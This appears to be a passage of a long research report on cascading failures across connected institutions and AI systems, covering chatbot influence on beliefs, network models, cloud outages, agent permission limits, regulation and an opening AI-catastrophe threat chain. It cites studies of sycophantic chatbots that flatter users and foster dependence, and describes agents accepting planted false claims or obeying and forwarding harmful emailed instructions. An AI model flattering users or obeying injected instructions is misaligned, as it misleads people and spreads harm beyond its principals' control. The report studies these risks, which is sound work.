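A feedback loop does not by itself make people lose their judgement. Shoppers and supermarkets also respond to each other. Schneider's more serious concern is that human agency may weaken gradually, without any single step that provokes resistance, as people come to trust chatbots as companions despite their errors and companies learn how to hold their attention. She presents this as an assessment of where current trends could lead. It would contribute to a longer-term loss of human influence, and would be very different from a faulty update that engineers can reverse in a day.

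### When a changed answer becomes a lasting belief

How many people a change affects depends heavily on how long it lasts. Suppose a chatbot has one billion weekly users, each with a 1% chance in any week of asking about a particular subject. Somebody then changes the chatbot's answer on that subject.

| Time until somebody reverses the change | People who receive the altered answer at least once |
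|---|---|
| 16 hours | 1 million |
| 5 days | 7 million |
| 1 year | 407 million |

For most of those people, the effect will partly fade. If the altered answer moves opinions by ten points and the effect fades as it did in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, about four points remain after a month. A change that lasts a year does more harm than a brief one because it reaches more people, and because those who ask again get the same answer, which may renew the effect.

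Reversing an update changes future answers but does not help people who have already read the old ones. OpenAI restored the earlier GPT-4o, and xAI deleted many of Grok's posts, but users would not have learned from either step that last week's advice was unsound. Even people who read an explicit correction may continue to rely on the original claim. In *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (1994), Johnson and Seifert gave people reports about a warehouse fire, including one that a closet had contained paint and gas cylinders and a later one that the closet had been empty. Many readers remembered the correction but still used the paint and gas to explain the fire.

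A chatbot's error can also persist after the chatbot has improved, because people repeat it. If someone believes a wrong answer and tells colleagues without saying where it came from, an information cascade can keep the error going. But friends who know better can talk a person out of a mistake within an hour.

AI can also make beliefs more accurate, and sometimes the effect lasts longer. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then responded to that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction had not faded two months later. A fact-checker who assessed a sample of the model's claims found almost all of them true.

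This result shows that a short conversation can have a lasting effect on an opinion people already hold. If anything, that strengthens the claim that one provider's change can alter what many people believe. But the result also seriously challenges the assumption that AI influence makes the public less well informed. A provider that improved its model's answers about vaccines, for example, could correct false beliefs in more people than most health campaigns reach.

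Competition offers another defence. ChatGPT's share of visits fell by more than 20 percentage points in the year to May 2026, so its users can evidently find alternatives. Competition works well against errors that annoy people, but it may work badly when people enjoy the errors. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which about 1,600 people considered a personal conflict. Those who received flattering answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated the answers as better and were more willing to use the model again. A provider that removed such flattery could therefore lose customers to one that kept it.

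OpenAI now tests models for sycophancy before release and says concerns about behaviour can block a launch even when users like the model. Such tests cover problems that a company already knows to look for. Shafiabady proposes that governments require audits of influential AI platforms for bias and patterns of influence. These audits might catch a slant that a provider had missed or preferred to keep.

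The companies' accounts of these incidents describe what the models wrote and how users rated it, but they do not measure what anybody came to believe. Providers could measure this when they test an update. OpenAI already tries new models on a small group of users before releasing them to everyone. Some users in that group, and some still using the old model, could agree to answer a few factual questions before the trial and again a month later. The difference between the two groups would show how much the update had changed users' beliefs and how much of the change had lasted.

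## How much to connect: integration against autonomy

A chatbot provider that reaches millions of people can spread a false belief to them or correct one. Most connections between institutions can similarly help or harm, so the best arrangement is probably somewhere between full integration and isolation.

Integration lets institutions pool capacity, so one that runs short can borrow from another. It also lets them learn from cases they never handled and correct mistakes faster, as Cloudflare did when it sent a working file to its whole network within minutes. Autonomy lets an institution keep operating when a connection fails and reach a judgement that doesn't repeat everyone else's mistake. It also preserves variety in how institutions respond to an event, so some of them may respond well.

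### Why isolation also fails

Suppose two electricity utilities can each generate 100 megawatts. Demand in each area is usually 80 megawatts but rises to 115 on one day in ten. Alone, each utility has to cut off some customers on about 36 days a year. With a power line between them, either can cover the other's shortage unless both areas peak on the same day. If the peaks are independent, that happens on about four days a year. To do as well alone, each utility would need another 15 megawatts of generating capacity, which would sit idle nine days in ten.

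However, the line also lets faults spread. If each utility has a major fault once in ten years, and any fault now blacks out both areas, each area has two blackouts a decade instead of one. Most customers would accept that in return for 32 fewer days of shortages a year. But if the same heatwaves cause the peaks in both areas, the line adds blackouts without preventing any shortages.

Isolation can also fail when AI agents divide up a job. If ten agents each do one part with a 5% chance of error, the chance of at least one error is 40%. A coordinator that catches three-quarters of the errors reduces it to 12%. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) derives results of this kind, assuming that errors are independent and that the coordinator always catches the same share. But coordination takes effort. Kim and colleagues found that doubling the number of agents roughly triples the number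 of exchanges. On a fixed budget, each agent in a team of more than three or four has too little left for its own reasoning.

### How many links two power grids should have

*Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht, 2011) models two networks that can pass load to each other. Grains of sand, which represent load, drop on random points in the networks. When a point holds as many grains as it has links, it topples and sends one grain along each link, which may topple its neighbours. A few grains disappear on the way, so the sand does not build up forever.

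The main simulations used two networks of 2,000 points each. Every point had three links within its own network and a probability *p* of an extra link to the other. As *p* rose from almost zero to about 0.075, the chance of a cascade toppling more than half of a given network fell by about 70%, but it rose again as *p* increased further. Where the risk was lowest, about 150 links joined the two networks, compared with 3,000 inside each.

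A few links help because most cascades are small enough for the neighbouring network to absorb the extra load. With many links, load can more easily return to the network it came from, and large cascades can more easily spread from one network to the other. Each new link also adds capacity, and in this model the load grows to fill it. In Buldyrev's model, a few links bring no such benefit because they only pass on failures.

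The best number of outside links depends on whose cascades matter and how large they are. Small cascades were rarest with no outside links. The largest cascades across both networks combined grew slightly as the level of outside linking, *p*, increased. They hardly grew when Brummitt and colleagues replaced internal links with outside ones instead of adding more, which suggests that the extra load from added links mainly caused the growth. When one network had three internal links per point and the other had four, the best *p* was about 0.05 for the first and 0.3 for the second, so their owners would disagree about how many outside links to build.

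The sandpile model does not include the laws that govern electric current, and it has no operators. Brummitt and colleagues also ran the model on the layouts of two real grids in the southeastern United States, which have eight links between them. Large cascades in one grid became smaller as the number of links rose from zero to eight and then to 16. This supports the claim that some connection helps, but it doesn't show how many links a real grid could have before adding more stopped helping.

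### Why dense lending absorbs small losses and spreads large ones

*Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) found that the best pattern of lending between banks depends on the size of the loss. Suppose ten banks owe one another large sums. After paying depositors, staff and taxes, each has $2 million to spare. One bank then suffers a loss and cannot repay the others in full. Any bank that loses more than $2 million as a result also fails.

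| Loss at one bank | Failures if each bank owes only the next one in a ring | Failures if every bank owes all the others equally | Failures in two separate groups of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| $9 million | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| $15 million | 7 | 1 | 5 |
| $25 million | 10 | 10 | 5 |

After a $15 million loss, the bank is $13 million short. If nine creditors share that equally, each loses about $1.4 million and survives. In the ring, a single creditor loses all $13 million, covers $2 million itself and passes on the other $11 million. The chain continues until seven banks have failed. After a $25 million loss, each of nine equal creditors would lose about $2.6 million, and all of them would fail. If the banks were in separate groups, only five would fail.

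The general threshold is the number of banks multiplied by each bank's spare money, or $20 million here. Below it, the fully linked network is the most stable and the ring the least. Above it, both are the least stable possible, and a network of weakly linked groups is more stable.

Separating the groups shifts more of the loss onto depositors and other outside creditors. In the $25 million case, they lose $15 million if the groups are separate, but only $5 million if all ten banks are linked. Fewer failures are still better in the model because every failed bank has to abandon a worthwhile project.

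For these results, Acemoglu and colleagues assume that all banks owe and lend the same total amount, and that nobody rescues a bank or renegotiates its debts. In the basic version, they also assume that only one bank suffers a loss and that its projects are worth nothing in a hurried sale, but they later relax both assumptions. The reversal depends on each bank having a cushion that can run out. In related work on industries that supply one another, where effects were proportional to their causes, a ring was as stable as any other evenly balanced network. So the result probably applies better to servers with limited capacity than to opinions.

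### When researchers learn more by hearing less

Sharing evidence can prevent an information cascade, but Zollman (2007) showed in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* that sharing evidence can also mislead a group if it affects what people investigate next.

His example has four medical researchers and a new treatment that is better than the old one. They put the chance that it is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Each uses the treatment they favour, so only the last two test the new one. Both get unlucky results, which happens 16% of the time. Once all four have seen both results, their estimates fall to 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%. All four now favour the old treatment, so nobody tests the new one again, and using the old one teaches them nothing about it. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, her estimate would have been 56%, and she would have kept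 testing the new treatment.

Zollman simulated small groups of such researchers. Groups in which each researcher heard from two neighbours found the better treatment more often than groups in which everyone heard from everyone else, but they took much longer. Among all possible networks of six people, four of the five most reliable had so few links that removing any link would have split the group. When links are sparse, a run of unlucky results reaches fewer researchers, so somebody elsewhere continues testing.

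*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) found that sparse links have an advantage only when the problem is very hard. In Zollman's simulations, the old treatment worked 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. Each researcher tried a treatment 1,000 times per round, so chance alone typically moved the result by 1.6 percentage points, 16 times the difference between the treatments. With ten researchers, the advantage fell below two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51% of the time, and vanished at 52.5%.

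Larger groups also gained little from sparse links. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the fully linked group was right 99.12% of the time and the sparse group 100%. But the sparse group took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the fully linked group. If each round were a month-long trial, the sparse group would take about 165 years and the fully linked group less than two.

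Rosenstock and colleagues also discuss a 2016 model by Kummerfeld and Zollman in which researchers sometimes try the option they think is worse. When researchers did this often enough, full communication gave better results on hard problems. A community could therefore pay a few people to keep testing an unpopular treatment and still share every result.

Experiments with people give mixed results. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) reviews studies in which dense networks did best on easy problems and sparser ones on hard problems. But Mason and Watts (2012) found that people in networks with shorter paths between members did better even on complex problems. They thought this was because people copied one another only partly and inaccurately, which preserved some variety.

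### Tests with AI agents

He, Kuhlman and Deng (2026), in *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*, repeated the Mason and Watts experiment with groups of 16 AI agents. The agents searched a grid for the point with the highest payoff, and each could see the choices and payoffs of three neighbours. Agents without further instructions began at the exact centre of the grid in 7,677 of 7,680 cases. Groups of these agents did about equally well in all eight networks tested.

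When He and colleagues told the agents to choose their first point at random, the average payoff rose by 9.4 points out of 100. Shorter paths then helped too, but the best and worst networks differed by less than three points. Sparse networks had no advantage on the hardest problems. In this task, starting from different places mattered more than the pattern of links, but the agents all ran on one open-weight model, and other models might behave differently.

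In *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that teams with a moderate number of links were the most accurate. They gave six agents general-knowledge questions and planted a right or wrong answer in one agent. A planted wrong answer had up to 19% less effect in a chain than in a fully linked team, but right answers also spread less well. The agents ran on GPT-3.5, which is several generations old.

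Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, explain why a middle level might exist. An agent needs enough links to collect a reliable majority of opinions, but few enough that false claims die out. Suppose each of 32 agents is right 65% of the time. To be right 90% of the time by majority vote, an agent must hear from 16 others. If *q* is the chance that an agent adopts a false claim it receives, and τ is the average number of times a link delivers the claim, the claim dies out only if

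number of links per agent < 1 / (*q* × τ).

With τ at 0.12 and *q* at one-third, the upper limit is 25, so any number of links from 16 to 24 satisfies both conditions. With *q* at two-thirds, the upper limit falls to 12.5, and no number does. The lower limit of 16 assumes independent errors, so agents that share many mistakes may never reach 90%.

The upper limit also assumes that each new link adds communication. If an agent instead divides a fixed amount of communication among its neighbours, adding links weakens each link and leaves the threshold unchanged.

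Niu and colleagues then planted false claims among six copies of Grok 4.3. The average number of neighbours who accepted the claim rose from 0.67 with two links per agent to 1.67 with five. However, the researchers had told each agent how reliable every source was, and the agents followed those figures exactly. The experiment confirms that more links expose more agents to an error, but it does not show that a middle level of connection works best.

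Links can matter even less in a game like Zollman's, where players choose repeatedly between uncertain options. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026), changing the network altered the results of such a game by less than 2%. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) reports that language models give most weight to a few of the sources they see, which may explain the small effect. A map of who can read whose messages may therefore be a poor guide to who influences whom. Overall, these tests give good evidence that extra links spread errors further, but only weak evidence that sparsely connected teams of agents reach better answers.

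### Strong links within groups and weak links between them

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon described a structure between isolation and full connection. Kolt and colleagues take their definition of a complex system from this essay. A system is nearly decomposable if the links within its parts are strong and the links between them are weak but not negligible. Each part behaves almost independently in the short run, but over the long run the parts affect one another, mainly through their overall condition rather than the details of what happens inside them.

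Simon used the example of heat in a building. Suppose temperature differences within a room halve every hour, while differences between well-insulated rooms halve every 100 hours. After five hours, 3% of a difference within a room remains, compared with 97% of a difference between rooms. If faults spread in the same way, operators would have days to stop one from reaching the next part of the system.

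Simon also used a story about two watchmakers to explain why such systems might be common. Their watches have 1,000 parts each, and whenever the telephone rings, the unfinished piece of work falls apart. One watchmaker first builds stable units of ten parts, and the other assembles the whole watch in one go. If each added part carries a 1% chance of an interruption, the watchmaker who builds units completes one on 90% of attempts, while the other completes a watch on about four attempts in 100,000.

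The sparsely linked power grids and the separate groups of banks both fit Simon's description. But his story explains how complex systems might arise and survive, not how closely their parts should be linked. Separation also has drawbacks, as it did for the banks after the $15 million loss.

A weak link can also become a strong one under stress, as happened when Microsoft's email gateway took on traffic from Teams. And weak links don't prevent common-cause failures.

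### When connecting pays for each institution but not for everyone

Suppose hospitals can join a shared computer network that saves each of them $2 million a year. Each hospital has a 1% chance per year of a serious computer fault. A fault at a hospital outside the network stops only that hospital, but a fault at a member hospital stops every member. A stoppage costs each affected hospital $10 million and its patients another $10 million, for which nobody compensates them.

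Each additional member therefore adds $0.1 million to a hospital's expected yearly loss (1% of $10 million), and the same amount to its patients' loss. With *n* members, the newest gains 2 − 0.1(*n* − 1) million dollars a year by joining. The total gain for all hospitals and patients is 2*n* − 0.2*n*(*n* − 1) million dollars a year.

| Members | Newest member's yearly gain | All members' yearly gain | Yearly gain including patients |
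|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.9 million | $3.8 million | $3.6 million |
| 6 | $1.5 million | $9 million | $6 million |
| 11 | $1.0 million | $11 million | $0 |
| 20 | $0.1 million | $2 million | −$36 million |

A hospital that considers only its own costs will still join as the 20th member. The hospitals as a group would do best with ten or eleven members, and hospitals and patients together with five or six. Membership can grow past these sizes without anyone being careless, because each new member ignores the risk it brings to the other hospitals and to patients, a risk economists call an externality.

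Banks may face a similar problem. In the working-paper version of their study, Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi show that banks consider how their lending and risk-taking affect their immediate creditors, but not the rest of the network. The resulting lending patterns can be worse for society than some available alternatives.

The case for limiting connection is strongest when the people who bear the loss cannot negotiate, leave or claim compensation. The hospitals could agree to stop at eleven members, but patients have no part in that agreement. A regulator could cap the network at six, or charge each new hospital $0.3 million a year for every existing member, which is the expected cost it imposes on others. With that charge, hospitals would stop joining after the sixth.

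A cap is a poor choice if a cheaper measure removes the danger. If a barrier stopped nine out of ten faults from spreading, a network of 20 hospitals would gain a total of $32.4 million a year, more than five times the best result without the barrier. A cap therefore makes more sense when no such barrier exists or nobody can show that it works. The calculation depends heavily on how often faults spread, which is hard to estimate for rare events.

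Some institutions connect too little. A utility that never runs short of power gains nothing from a line to a neighbour that often runs short, so it may refuse to build one even when the two areas together would benefit. In this case, a payment from the neighbour would help more than a limit on connections.

Limits can also have side effects. The US Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, restricts a large financial firm's exposure to any single counterparty. Acemoglu and colleagues found that larger debts between banks make a system more fragile, however the banks are linked, which supports such a limit. But if banks respond by spreading the same lending over more partners, the system moves closer to the fully linked network. That would protect the banks from small losses but leave them all vulnerable to a very large one.

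### Capacity, data, models and decisions

Institutions can share some things and keep others separate. Spare capacity is worth sharing widely if shortages rarely coincide and the lender can stop lending before it runs short itself. Two hospitals in different cities can usually lend each other beds, but this helps little in a pandemic that fills both.

The case for sharing data is even stronger, because Zollman's objection applies only to very hard problems. But the timing of sharing matters. In work by He and colleagues, agents did better when they began in different places, and Hemmatian and colleagues describe research in which groups whose links grew gradually outperformed groups with any fixed network. Hospitals could therefore record their own readings of difficult scans before they see anyone else's.

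The safety of sharing a model still depends mainly on whether harm grows faster than the number of simultaneous errors. By this test, sharing is safer for hospitals that read scans than for banks that assess loans.

Shared decisions are necessary when conflicting local choices would be dangerous, as when two control centres handle the same aircraft. Reaching them may require dense links. In *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026), only fully linked teams of AI agents consistently reached agreement, though a message board that every agent could read might also work. Elsewhere there is a good case for letting each institution decide for itself, even if they all share the same data. If every hospital adopts a new treatment on the same day, doctors have no current patients on the old one with whom to compare the results.

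## Barriers that keep a local fault local

The 20 hospitals on a shared network gained far more from a barrier that stopped most faults than from a cap on membership. Containing a fault means blocking a particular path it spreads along, and a barrier on one path may leave another open. A hospital that disconnects from the network can no longer receive a fault through it, but will still crash if it has installed the same faulty update as the others.

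### Spare capacity and isolation

Spare capacity prevents an overload by absorbing the work of whatever has failed. Suppose a cloud company divides a region into three equal zones. If one fails, the other two each take on half its work, so none can normally run above 67% of its capacity. At 80%, losing one zone would push the others to 120%. This leaves a third of the equipment idle on an ordinary day.

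Isolation limits how far the extra work can spread. The ten servers described earlier, each running at 80%, could survive two failures but not three. If their owner splits them into two groups of five that cannot pass traffic to each other, any three failures take down exactly one group, and half the customers keep their service. But each group can survive only one failure. If two servers fail at random, there is a 44% chance that both are in the same group. Half the customers then lose their service, whereas the single pool would have kept serving everyone.

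An outage in London tested both barriers. Google Cloud (2026) reported that one of its three zones there lost power at about 7 a.m. on 20 October 2026. The power failure stayed in that zone, but nine minutes later software began to redirect that zone's work to the other two, which ran short of processing capacity. Some shared control software also kept sending requests to the failed zone and waiting for replies. As a result, some customers with nothing in the failed zone had errors too.

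Engineers then added barriers by hand. They stopped sending requests to the failed zone, gave priority in the other two zones to customers who had reserved capacity, and later let work back in gradually. The data halls had power again by 8:20, but the zone's virtual servers did not return until after noon because staff first checked that the stored data was intact. This delay allowed an orderly recovery. By contrast, when AWS brought back its database in 2025, the backlog arrived all at once and caused a second failure.

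### Releasing changes gradually

A gradual release sends a change to a few machines first, so that engineers can find a defect before it reaches the rest. How well this works depends on how often the defect causes failures. If it crashes one machine in 10,000 per day, a trial on 1,000 machines has about a 10% chance of exposing it in one day and a 63% chance in ten. A trial of any length will miss the defect if the condition that triggers it doesn't occur before the trial ends.

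Releasing code one region at a time failed to keep a fault local at Google Cloud on 12 June 2025, according to Google's incident report, which is reproduced in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025). Two weeks earlier, Google had added a feature to Service Control, the program that checks whether each request is authorised and within the customer's quota. Google released the new code region by region, but the code never ran during the release because only a new policy could trigger it. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, Google added a policy that accidentally contained blank fields. Its systems copied the policy worldwide within seconds, as they do with all quota settings. The new code could not handle the blanks, and Service Control crashed repeatedly in every region.

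Staff identified the cause within ten minutes. The feature had an off switch, and they finished applying it everywhere about 40 minutes after the crashes began. Smaller regions recovered first. In some larger ones, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database they all read, and recovery in the Iowa region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. Service Control lacked the standard precaution of waiting a random and steadily longer time before each new attempt. If 1,000 programs each wait a random time of up to 100 seconds, the database receives about ten requests a second instead of 1,000 at once. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (2025) suggests that this precaution is hard to test because a system rarely runs in the conditions that trigger it.

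Google had released the code in stages but not the data that activated it, much as CrowdStrike had a year earlier. If the policy had gone to one region every ten minutes, staff might have stopped it after the second region. Google promised to copy such data in stages from then on and to put every change to critical programs behind a flag, a setting that switches a feature on for a few projects at a time. It said a flag would have exposed this fault before it affected customers.

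Rolling out a change in stages takes longer. The delay hardly matters for a quota setting, but when attackers are already using a security flaw, each extra stage leaves the machines still waiting for the fix exposed for longer.

Google's other main remedy was to make Service Control "fail open", so that requests still go through when a check breaks. This is sensible for quotas, because at worst some customers exceed their limits for an hour, but it would be a bad rule for a check on who may read medical records, because unauthorized people could then read them whenever the check broke.

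### Trading halts

A trading halt interrupts feedback by stopping programs from reacting to one another's latest trades. It gives buyers time to return but doesn't change the rules that make funds sell. The best-known success is the five-second pause just before prices recovered in the Flash Crash.

A halt can also speed up the selling it is meant to stop. Investors who expect the market to close soon have a reason to sell before they are locked in. Economists call this the magnet effect. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused trading for 15 minutes if an index of large companies fell 5%, and closed the market for the day if it fell 7%. The index reached both limits on 4 January, the rule's first trading day, and again on 7 January, when it reached the second limit within about two minutes of the pause ending. Regulators suspended the rule that night.

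Chinese shares were already falling for other reasons, so the episode does not show how much of the selling the rule caused. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, a later paper by Hui Chen and colleagues, presents a theoretical model in which prices become more volatile as a halt approaches and the rule makes the limit more likely to be reached.

The American experience is more reassuring. US exchanges pause trading for 15 minutes after a 7% fall and again after a 13% fall. In March 2020 the market reached the first limit on four days and never reached the second. The US limits are six percentage points apart, while China's were two points apart. The wider gap probably matters, because sellers have less reason to hurry when the next limit is far away.

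A halt must also cover every market where the same selling can continue, which the 2010 pause did not. Halts suit only activities that can wait. A bank that suspended withdrawals to slow a run, for example, would give depositors at other banks a reason to withdraw their money quickly.

### Different models and suppliers

A second supplier protects against a common cause of failure only to the extent that it differs from the first. Suppose each of two AI services is unavailable 0.1% of the time, or about nine hours a year. If their outages are independent, both are down together for about half a minute a year. If one outage in ten has a cause that stops both, such as a failure at a cloud company they both rent from, they are down together for about 53 minutes a year.

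The London data centre had this kind of ineffective duplicate. Either of two controllers could start the emergency generators, so that one could take over if the other failed. Both ran the same program and read the same sensors. Staff had opened a breaker to disconnect one of the two mains supplies for repairs, but the cable on the far side was still live. When the other supply failed, both controllers registered the live cable as a working source, and neither started the generators.

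Several models from one company can share a weak point too. On 27 February 2026, Google changed the settings of a safety filter that all its Gemini models use, according to Google Cloud's *Service Health* (2026). The filter failed, and customers using Gemini 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 had more errors than usual for about two hours. An older Gemini model kept as a backup would have been little help. Google could have kept the models available by letting requests skip the filter, but they would have run without its protection.

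Shared errors of judgement are harder to avoid, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Before paying for a second model, a bank could test it on past loans that the first one misjudged. If the second model also misjudges 70 out of 100 of those loans, it can catch at most the other 30. A second supplier also requires another contract, more testing and staff who know both systems. As Perrow argued about safety devices, the software that switches between the two systems can fail as well.

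### Source checks and limits on AI agents

Permission limits reduce how many others an AI agent can reach, and source checks reduce the chance that each of them accepts an error or instruction. Suppose each email assistant can write to 500 others, each with a 0.4% chance of obeying a harmful instruction and passing it on. Each affected assistant then affects two others on average (*R* = 2), so the instruction can spread widely. If each assistant can write to only 100 others without approval, *R* falls to 0.4, and the instruction soon dies out.

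If an agent sends 200 messages a day and a person spends 30 seconds checking each one before approving it, the checks take 100 minutes. Asking for approval only when the agent writes to somebody new might reduce that to ten messages and five minutes, and the person is more likely to read ten messages properly than 200.

Permission limits do not stop an agent from including false statements in the messages it is allowed to send. To guard against these, the receiving system must be able to trace each claim to its source. If ten agents repeat a claim from one web page, the claim still has only one source. Xie and colleagues tested claim-checking software that worked well, but it relied on a record of confirmed facts, which many organisations do not have. The evidence for both barriers comes mostly from laboratories and from arithmetic like the example above.

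Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, make a related case for limiting the autonomy of AI that operates physical equipment in critical infrastructure. In their view, such systems can handle the kinds of uncertainty that statistics can represent, but struggle with cascades that go beyond the assumptions of their training. Limiting autonomy only helps if people can take over when a system reaches its limits.

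### What a manual fallback needs

The London staff had a fallback, but it took longer than the seven minutes or so that the site's batteries lasted. Staff first tried to move the load through the control system, which blocked the transfer because of the same false reading that had stopped the generators. They then switched to a standby supply, and power began to return at 7:54, an hour after the cable failed. Google has since updated the manual steps so that staff can finish them before the batteries run out, and staff practise them twice per shift.

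A fallback also needs information that does not come from the failed system. The June 2025 Google Cloud outage took down Google's own status page, and the first public notice appeared about an hour after the crashes began. Some customers also lost their monitoring because it ran on Google Cloud. A hospital that plans to schedule by hand needs a recent list of appointments stored somewhere its scheduling software cannot reach.

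A manual fallback also needs enough trained people. Suppose a hospital's software books 600 appointments a day and a clerk can book 60. If the software fails, three clerks can book only 180, so somebody must decide in advance which patients come first. Most organisations also seem unable to replace their software with manual work for long. Only 15% of respondents to a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training company, said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations for more than 48 hours, according to The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*. The respondents were judging their own employers, and those who had never tried working manually may have been too optimistic.

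Practicing without the automated system is the only good way to find out, but it takes time and carries some risk. In London, a routine generator test found a real fault. Six days later, the second mains supply was disconnected for the repair, which left the site relying on one cable.

Part of the fallback can be built into the AI system. Sandle (2026), in *When banking AI meets cloud failure*, argues that banks should design AI not only to be accurate but also to stay under control when the infrastructure around it breaks. For example, if a fraud model loses access to customers' payment histories, it could pass doubtful cases to staff instead of judging them on the little data it has left.

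### How the law treats shared dependence

Three sets of European rules now deal with dependence on a few technology companies.

| Rules | Who comes under them | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Technology suppliers that are critical to EU finance | Applies since January 2025; 19 suppliers named in November 2025 |
| UK critical third parties regime | Suppliers whose failure could threaten UK financial stability | Rules in force since January 2025; oversight of the first four suppliers since July 2026 |
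| EU AI Act, provisions on systemic risk | Developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models | Duties apply since August 2025; enforcement powers since August 2026 |

Under DORA, financial firms keep registers of their technology contracts. European supervisors used these registers to choose the critical suppliers, based on how important each one was and how easily firms could replace it, as ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains. The supervisors examine those suppliers and issue recommendations. In their first annual report on incidents, they attributed a third of technology failures to third parties, according to Walker (2026), in *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*. But Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, reported that the supervisors'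 control over cloud companies could still be limited, although the list includes some EU subsidiaries.

DORA may soon apply directly to AI developers. Officials at a meeting in Paris on 2 December 2026 indicated that they expected this, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026), but it has not yet been decided.

The first four companies under the UK regime are Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. None is a specialist AI developer. In January 2026, a parliamentary committee had urged the Treasury to add the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* states that banks and other firms remain responsible for managing their own suppliers.

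UK oversight covers only the resilience of these companies' services to UK finance, and DORA has a similar focus. A model that misjudged the same loans at 50 banks but never went offline might therefore count as resilient.

The AI Act comes closer to covering such errors. It defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that significantly affects the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because they harm health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The effect must also be one that can be "propagated at scale across the value chain". The Act presumes that a model is capable enough if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the European Commission can designate other models for reasons that include how many businesses use them. Developers of these models must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents.

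This definition attaches the risk to a single model, whereas financial regulators usually use "systemic risk" to mean the risk that a whole system fails. Ten modest models that made the same mistakes could do systemic harm even if none of them met the definition. The code of practice that accompanies the Act has the same focus. According to DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), it requires each provider to decide who oversees, owns, monitors and checks its risks, and all of those people answer to the same company.

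### Carnegie's case for acting early

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act. In *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment study focused on US critical infrastructure, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) recommend that governments and companies apply established resilience practices to AI now, while they are still installing it. They note that AI increasingly helps to run power grids, transport and communications, and that it also depends on electricity, water and telecommunications, so a failure can travel in either direction. They also expect AI to replace staff gradually, which would leave fewer people able to step in if it fails.

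Pendleton and colleagues warn that AI systems will become prohibitively expensive to change once infrastructure depends on them. Their main precedent is the internet. American utilities began connecting their systems to it in the 1990s and have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. Kolasky's *From Code to Concrete* separately calls for mapping and stress-testing the infrastructure that AI runs on.

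AI changes so fast that a standard written for this year's models may not suit next year's. This is a good reason not to write detailed rules about the models themselves, but it is a weaker argument against measures such as staged releases, separate sources of information and practised manual controls, which do not depend on which model an operator uses. These measures would also be the hardest to add after the experienced staff have left.

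### What no single institution or regulator can see

Suppose 100 firms use one cloud company and all name the same backup, which has room for only 20 of them. Each firm's plan could pass a test on its own, but 80 would fail in a real outage. Something like this happened in London, where some customers tried to move their work out of the failed zone but couldn't because the other zones were short of capacity.

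Banks, AI companies and financial supervisors each see only part of the system. A bank can read its own contracts but not its rivals' backup plans. An AI company doesn't know what its customers decide based on its answers. A financial supervisor can compare the registers of many banks, but not those of the hospitals and utilities that rent from the same data centre. PayTechLaw's *Digital Resilience in Reality* adds that a firm can have its register and contracts in order and still not understand what its operations depend on.

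Shared errors are even harder to see, because no contract records how often two models make the same mistake. Supervisors could measure this by sending the same test cases to many institutions and comparing the answers. If 40 banks all approved the same bad loan, the test would reveal a shared error that no bank could have found alone. The results would also show the system's weak points, so supervisors would need to keep the results from attackers.

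## Whether a cascade could become a catastrophe

None of the cascades described so far came close to threatening civilisation. To do that, a disruption would have to get past the barriers in many sectors at once and then overwhelm efforts to repair the damage. Several researchers think AI could make this possible, but they disagree about how.

### Five links that each need evidence

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, divide the argument into steps, because people often mistake evidence for one step for evidence of the whole. A simplified version of their chain has five links:

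1. A fault, an attack or a bad decision disrupts one organisation or network.
2. The disruption spreads to other sectors that depend on it.
3. Spare capacity, shut-offs and manual fallbacks fail to contain it.
4. The harm grows until it affects much of the world.
5. People cannot restore what they have lost.

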